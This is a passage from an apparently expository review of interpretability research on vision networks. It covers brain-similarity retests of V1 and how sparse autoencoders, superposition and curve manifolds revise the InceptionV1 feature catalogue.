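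Two further results added to the doubt. In August, Leutenegger (2026) reported in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* that the V1 difference disappeared when the networks processed the photographs at 32 pixels, the size used in training, instead of 224. The average brightness of each photograph alone also scored 0.054 at V1, as high as the untrained network. Reaching this score therefore does not require oriented filters, random or learned.

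### The November 2026 retest

*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, November 2026) traced the untrained network's advantage largely to how the brain data had been normalized. Some voxels respond more than others to almost any image, which creates a pattern common to all photographs. If left in the data, this pattern can hide the differences between photographs.

Suppose two photographs produce opposite patterns in three voxels, (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 2, −1), which have a correlation of −1. If a common pattern of (10, 0, −10) is added to both, the measured responses become (11, −2, −9) and (9, 2, −11), and their correlation rises to 0.94. The photographs now look almost identical by this measure, and the remaining differences between pairs of photographs depend largely on how strongly each photograph drives the common pattern.

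Removing this pattern from the original data reduced the V1 difference from 0.030 to 0.005. Leutenegger then predicted that the untrained network's advantage would appear in a second dataset, with eight people, if the common pattern stayed in. As predicted, the untrained network led by 0.116 with the raw data, but it trailed by 0.012 with that dataset's standard normalization.

The trained network did better on a different test in both datasets, and for all eight people in the second. Leutenegger fitted weights to predict each voxel from the first layer's output, much as Cadena and colleagues had done for cells. A pattern common to all images does not affect this test, because the fit includes a constant for each voxel.

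Of the 88 predictions that Leutenegger wrote down before the retest, 24 failed. One comparison in the first dataset, using a different measure of distance, still favored the untrained network for unknown reasons. But the original claim that untrained networks match V1 better no longer holds in general, and Leutenegger has added a note to both earlier papers saying that it is not robust.

Training improved the predictions, but this does not show that learned edge or color filters were responsible. Leutenegger also tried a simple baseline that records only brightness and local contrast in each part of the image. In both datasets, this baseline predicted V1 better than every network tested this way.

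| Predictor of V1 in the second dataset | Typical correlation with voxel responses |
|---|---|
| Brightness and local contrast | 0.417 |
| Trained network | 0.395 |
| Untrained network | 0.342 |

In the first dataset, a bank of Gabor filters scored close to zero, although similar filters had explained 45.6% of the explainable variance in macaque cells. The two studies used different scores, and Leutenegger averaged the filters' outputs over large parts of each photograph. Even so, the contrast suggests that this kind of fMRI comparison is a weak test of oriented filters and that single-cell recordings are a better one.

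Current benchmarks have some of the same problems. Brain-Score, a platform that ranks networks by their similarity to brain recordings, includes V1 and V2 responses to 135 images from the 2013 texture experiment. Leutenegger recommended that such platforms keep one fixed main score but also publish how the leading networks rank under other normalizations. He also recommended that researchers compare networks with simple brightness and contrast baselines. In the second dataset, the two small networks reached only 10% to 15% of a conservative estimate of the best possible similarity score for V1. The November study did not retest V2, so it is unclear whether the untrained network's smaller advantage in V2 has the same cause.

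## Features that the single-unit catalogue missed, 2024–2026

The 2020 catalogue assigned each unit to one family, which works only if the unit detects one kind of pattern. Olah and colleagues knew of exceptions. Their best-known example, unit 55 in mixed4e, responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Its feature visualizations contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the unit does not seem to detect a subtle property they share. The double-curve units in mixed3b posed a similar problem, because each responds to curves in two very different orientations. Since 2024, researchers have searched the early layers for features made up of several units acting together.

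### More features than units

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed an explanation for polysemantic units. A layer with n units has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are almost perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents each feature as one of these almost perpendicular directions, with some interference between features.

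Here is an example with three features in two dimensions, 120° apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The layer's activity is the sum of the directions of the features present. The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activity with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU.

| Features present | Activity | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
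|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that appears alone is recovered perfectly, two that appear together are recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. The scheme therefore suits rare features. If each feature appears independently in 1% of images, only about 1% of the images that contain any feature contain more than one. Units with a ReLU cannot output the negative values in this example, but overlapping combinations of positive values can also work if the next layer has a negative bias that removes the interference.

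Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features and then recover them. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important ones when all five were usually present. When the features were rare, it stored additional ones in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Networks without a ReLU never did this. The experiment shows that training can produce superposition, but the team said it was very unclear how far the results applied to real networks.

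If superposition occurs in InceptionV1, a unit can respond to unrelated things because it contributes to several features. A feature can also have no unit of its own, and a survey of single units would then miss it.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder looks for these directions in a layer's recorded activity. Let x be the list of unit responses at one position of an image. The autoencoder computes

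fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ) and x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the detection weights eᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants cᵢ and b to minimize

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the total strength of the active features. It includes the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making every fᵢ smaller and every dᵢ longer. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding method for photographs balanced the same two goals, but it searched for the best coefficients for each patch, whereas an autoencoder computes them in one step.

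For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained autoencoders on all five early layers. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many features as its layer had units. She sampled activity from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favoring those with strong responses because most positions, such as those in backgrounds, produce little activity.

| Layer | Units included | Features |
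|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 768 |
| mixed3a | 128 (3 × 3 branch) | 1,024 |
| mixed3b | 96 (5 × 5 branch) | 768 |

### Missing curves and divided units

Gorton tested the mixed3b features with the same kind of drawn curves the OpenAI team had used. Some features closely matched known curve units. Others responded most strongly to orientations in the gaps between those units, so the layer carries information about curves that no single curve unit detects well.

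In conv2d1, the autoencoder separated the brightness-gradient, color-contrast and complex Gabor parts of the uncategorized unit 44. One of the resulting features, 196, responds fairly consistently to a brightness gradient across its whole range of activity. Unit 376 in mixed3b, which responds to boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, split into a generic boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation.

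The double-curve unit 359 contributed mainly to two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve feature's maximum response fell and those of the single-curve features rose.

This supports her suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because a stronger penalty favors the merged description whether or not the network treats the double curve as a separate feature. When an image contains only one of the two curves, a single-curve feature that includes unit 359's response can represent that curve by itself, while a separate double-curve feature adds to the penalty.

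Gorton called the work a very early report. She chose the examples and did not measure what share of features were interpretable or how many of the 1,056 units divide in this way. For these examples, she sampled photographs at ten levels of activity, which helps catch features that look consistent only in their strongest responses. She did not remove features from the network to test whether later layers depend on them.

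Another limit came from training autoencoders on single branches. Gorton had expected each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best, but when she later trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b, many features extended across branches. Curve features were among the most concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch, which fits the earlier finding that all 30 curve-related units are there. Even so, the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in that branch. The original features remain valid, but autoencoders trained on one branch can miss features that depend on several.

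### Families defined by rotation and reflection

Gorton's group crosscoder replaced part of the OpenAI team's sorting by eye with the rule that two features belong together if rotating or mirroring one gives the other. It used 32 versions of each image, at 16 angles, each with and without a mirror flip.

The rule also implies how many members a complete family should have. Divide 32 by the number of versions in which the feature looks the same as the original, counting the original itself:

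| Idealized feature | Versions that look the same | Distinct members |
|---|---|---|
| Round color center-surround | 32 | 1 |
| Straight line | 4 | 8 |
| Simple curve | 2 | 16 |
| Spiral | 1 | 32 |

Using 32 angles instead of 16 would double every total except the first, which would stay at 1. Either way, a family of curves needs twice as many orientations as a family of lines, because a line looks the same after half a turn.

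Rotation and reflection cannot explain every family in the catalogue. They do not turn a blue center-surround into a green one or a small circle into a large one, nor do they explain why nine black-and-white units that all respond to the absence of color belong together. Gorton suggested adding changes of size and hue to the rule, which might recover more families, but researchers would still be choosing which changes count.

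### Curves as a continuous feature

A curve can have any orientation, so there may be no correct number of curve features. The extra detectors in the gaps between known orientations could be features the network uses, or they could result from giving the autoencoder more features than the network has.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on points on a circle. A manifold here is a smooth set of activity patterns, such as the loop that a layer's activity traces as a curve rotates. The autoencoders kept lowering their loss by covering the circle with more and more features, each active over a smaller arc.

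The penalty explains why. Suppose n features of length 1 are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. A point halfway between two neighbors can be reconstructed exactly if the two have a total strength of

1 / cos(180°/n).

With evenly spaced features, a point on the unit circle midway between two neighbouring features needs a total strength of 1.41 with 4 features, 1.08 with 8 and 1.01 with 24. A point that lies on a feature always needs a strength of 1. Adding features therefore reduces the penalty, even though two dimensions are enough to describe every point.

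In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold of this kind, an autoencoder with 100 million features found only 3 million distinct ones and used most of the rest to represent the manifold. However, when the pattern varied in strength as well as position, which Michaud and colleagues considered more realistic, adding features to the manifold stopped helping at about two per dimension. They also trained an autoencoder with 7,680 features on mixed3b and found that a meaningful fraction were almost identical to another feature. The experiment did not show whether these were neighbors on a manifold or just duplicates, which the penalty hardly discourages.

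*Structuring Sparsity*, whose authors include Nick Cammarata, the first author of *Curve Detectors*, replaced single directions with blocks of directions:

x ≈ Σ_g z_g D_g, with only a few blocks active at once.

D_g contains the directions in block g, and z_g is a vector of coordinates within the block. Its length gives the feature's strength, and the coordinates distinguish the feature's versions, such as curves at different angles. The penalty depends on how many blocks are active, so using several directions within one block does not increase it.

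In a test on artificial data that combined known circles, spheres and other shapes, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, while groups of ordinary autoencoder features recovered about 53%. The test favored the block method because the data matched its assumptions.

In InceptionV1, one block with 16 directions stayed active for curves at every orientation. Researchers rotated a drawn curve through a full circle and split the block's output into harmonics, waves that repeat a whole number of times per turn. As a control, they kept the first harmonic of the input and replaced the rest with noise of equal energy.

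| Share of variation | First harmonic | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's response, before the block | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| Curve block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Control with noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The first harmonic distinguishes all directions, but the second repeats after half a turn, so it cannot distinguish a curve from the same curve upside down. *Structuring Sparsity* uses this to explain why some curve units in the 2020 work respond again after a 180° rotation.

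The control rules out noise as the source of the higher harmonics, but narrowly tuned units would also produce them. A response proportional to cos θ falls to half its maximum at 60° from the preferred angle, whereas the response of curve unit 379 is near zero at about 45°. Describing such narrow tuning as a sum of waves requires higher harmonics. The result is therefore compatible with both ten separate curve units and a single continuous feature.

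*Structuring Sparsity* calls the large number of curve features an artifact of the autoencoder. That argument is persuasive for the extra features, whose number depends on the autoencoder's size, but weaker for the ten units, which are part of InceptionV1. The network applies the ReLU to each unit separately, which Elhage and colleagues argue gives single-unit directions a special status. A continuous loop may better describe what the layer represents, but the units are still needed to explain how the network computes it.

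### Dependence on dictionary size and random seed

An autoencoder's list of features, called its dictionary, also depends on choices unrelated to the network under study. Most of the evidence comes from language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights and matched the features from different runs. They counted a feature as shared if matching by detection weights and matching by direction both gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs shared only 42% of their features on the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% on Llama 3 8B.

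Smaller dictionaries and the type of penalty in the formula for L gave more stable results. Gorton used both, so her features may recur more often than these figures suggest. However, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* does not compare random seeds.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) report that an autoencoder's dictionary size changes its features in two ways. They moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones trained on the same language model. Some features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed information. Others repeated what the smaller autoencoder already contained, divided more finely or combined in new ways.

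A fur-specific boundary detector could be a real feature of mixed3b or a combination of a boundary feature and a fur feature. A larger dictionary can lower the sparsity penalty by combining features. For example, if images contain three colors and three shapes, six features can describe every colored shape with two active at a time, while nine features, such as "blue square", can do so with only one active. Training autoencoders of several sizes on the layer would help distinguish a real feature from a combination.

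Two sparse autoencoder runs can learn different features that describe the same activity. One run might learn eight curve features at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on, while another learns them at 22.5°, 67.5°, 112.5° and so on. Both sets cover the circle equally well. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, proposed this as a natural reason for disagreement between runs. They also found that autoencoders often mix features that cover a small part of a manifold with features that span much of it.

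Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested a similar idea by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features recurred either almost always or almost never. The unstable features changed direction from run to run but stayed within a similar region of activity space. Removing them harmed the reconstruction much less than removing stable features, even when the team removed four times as many unstable ones. In 2015, Li and colleagues had seen something similar in retrained classifiers, where small groups of units matched better than single units.

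Attempts to make dictionaries more stable have had mixed results. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) studied the problem in vision models, including ConvNeXt, and proposed building each feature from a weighted average of real activity patterns. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributed the improvement largely to shared starting points and the choice of similarity measure. If every run starts with the same features, agreement between the final features is weak evidence that each run found them independently. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gave a theoretical argument for why ordinary autoencoders are unstable and changed their design and training to make them more consistent.

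### Changes to the catalogue

The newer methods support some of the 2020 families and suggest changes to others:

| Entry in the catalogue | Evidence since 2024 | Likely revision |
|---|---|---|
| Curves | Extra features fill the gaps, and one block covers every angle | Keep the family, but treat orientation as continuous |
| Lines | Features repeat after half a turn | Keep |
| Boundaries | One unit splits into generic and fur-specific parts | Keep, with finer divisions |
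| Divots and corners | Features range gradually from rounded to angular | Treat the border as approximate |
| Double curves | One unit separates mainly into two single curves | Probably not a separate family |
| Uncategorized unit 44 in conv2d1 | Splits into three known kinds of feature | Assign its parts to different families |

Curve features also appear outside convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes autoencoder features in transformers that respond to curves. The researchers tested these features by drawing curves at many angles and plotting each feature's strongest response.

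There is much less evidence for revising the rest of the catalogue. Gorton gives one example feature each from conv2d0 and conv2d2, and the group crosscoder covered only mixed3b. No one has run a comparable test of whether the members of the color-contrast, texture and black-and-white families are single features, mixtures or points on a continuous range.
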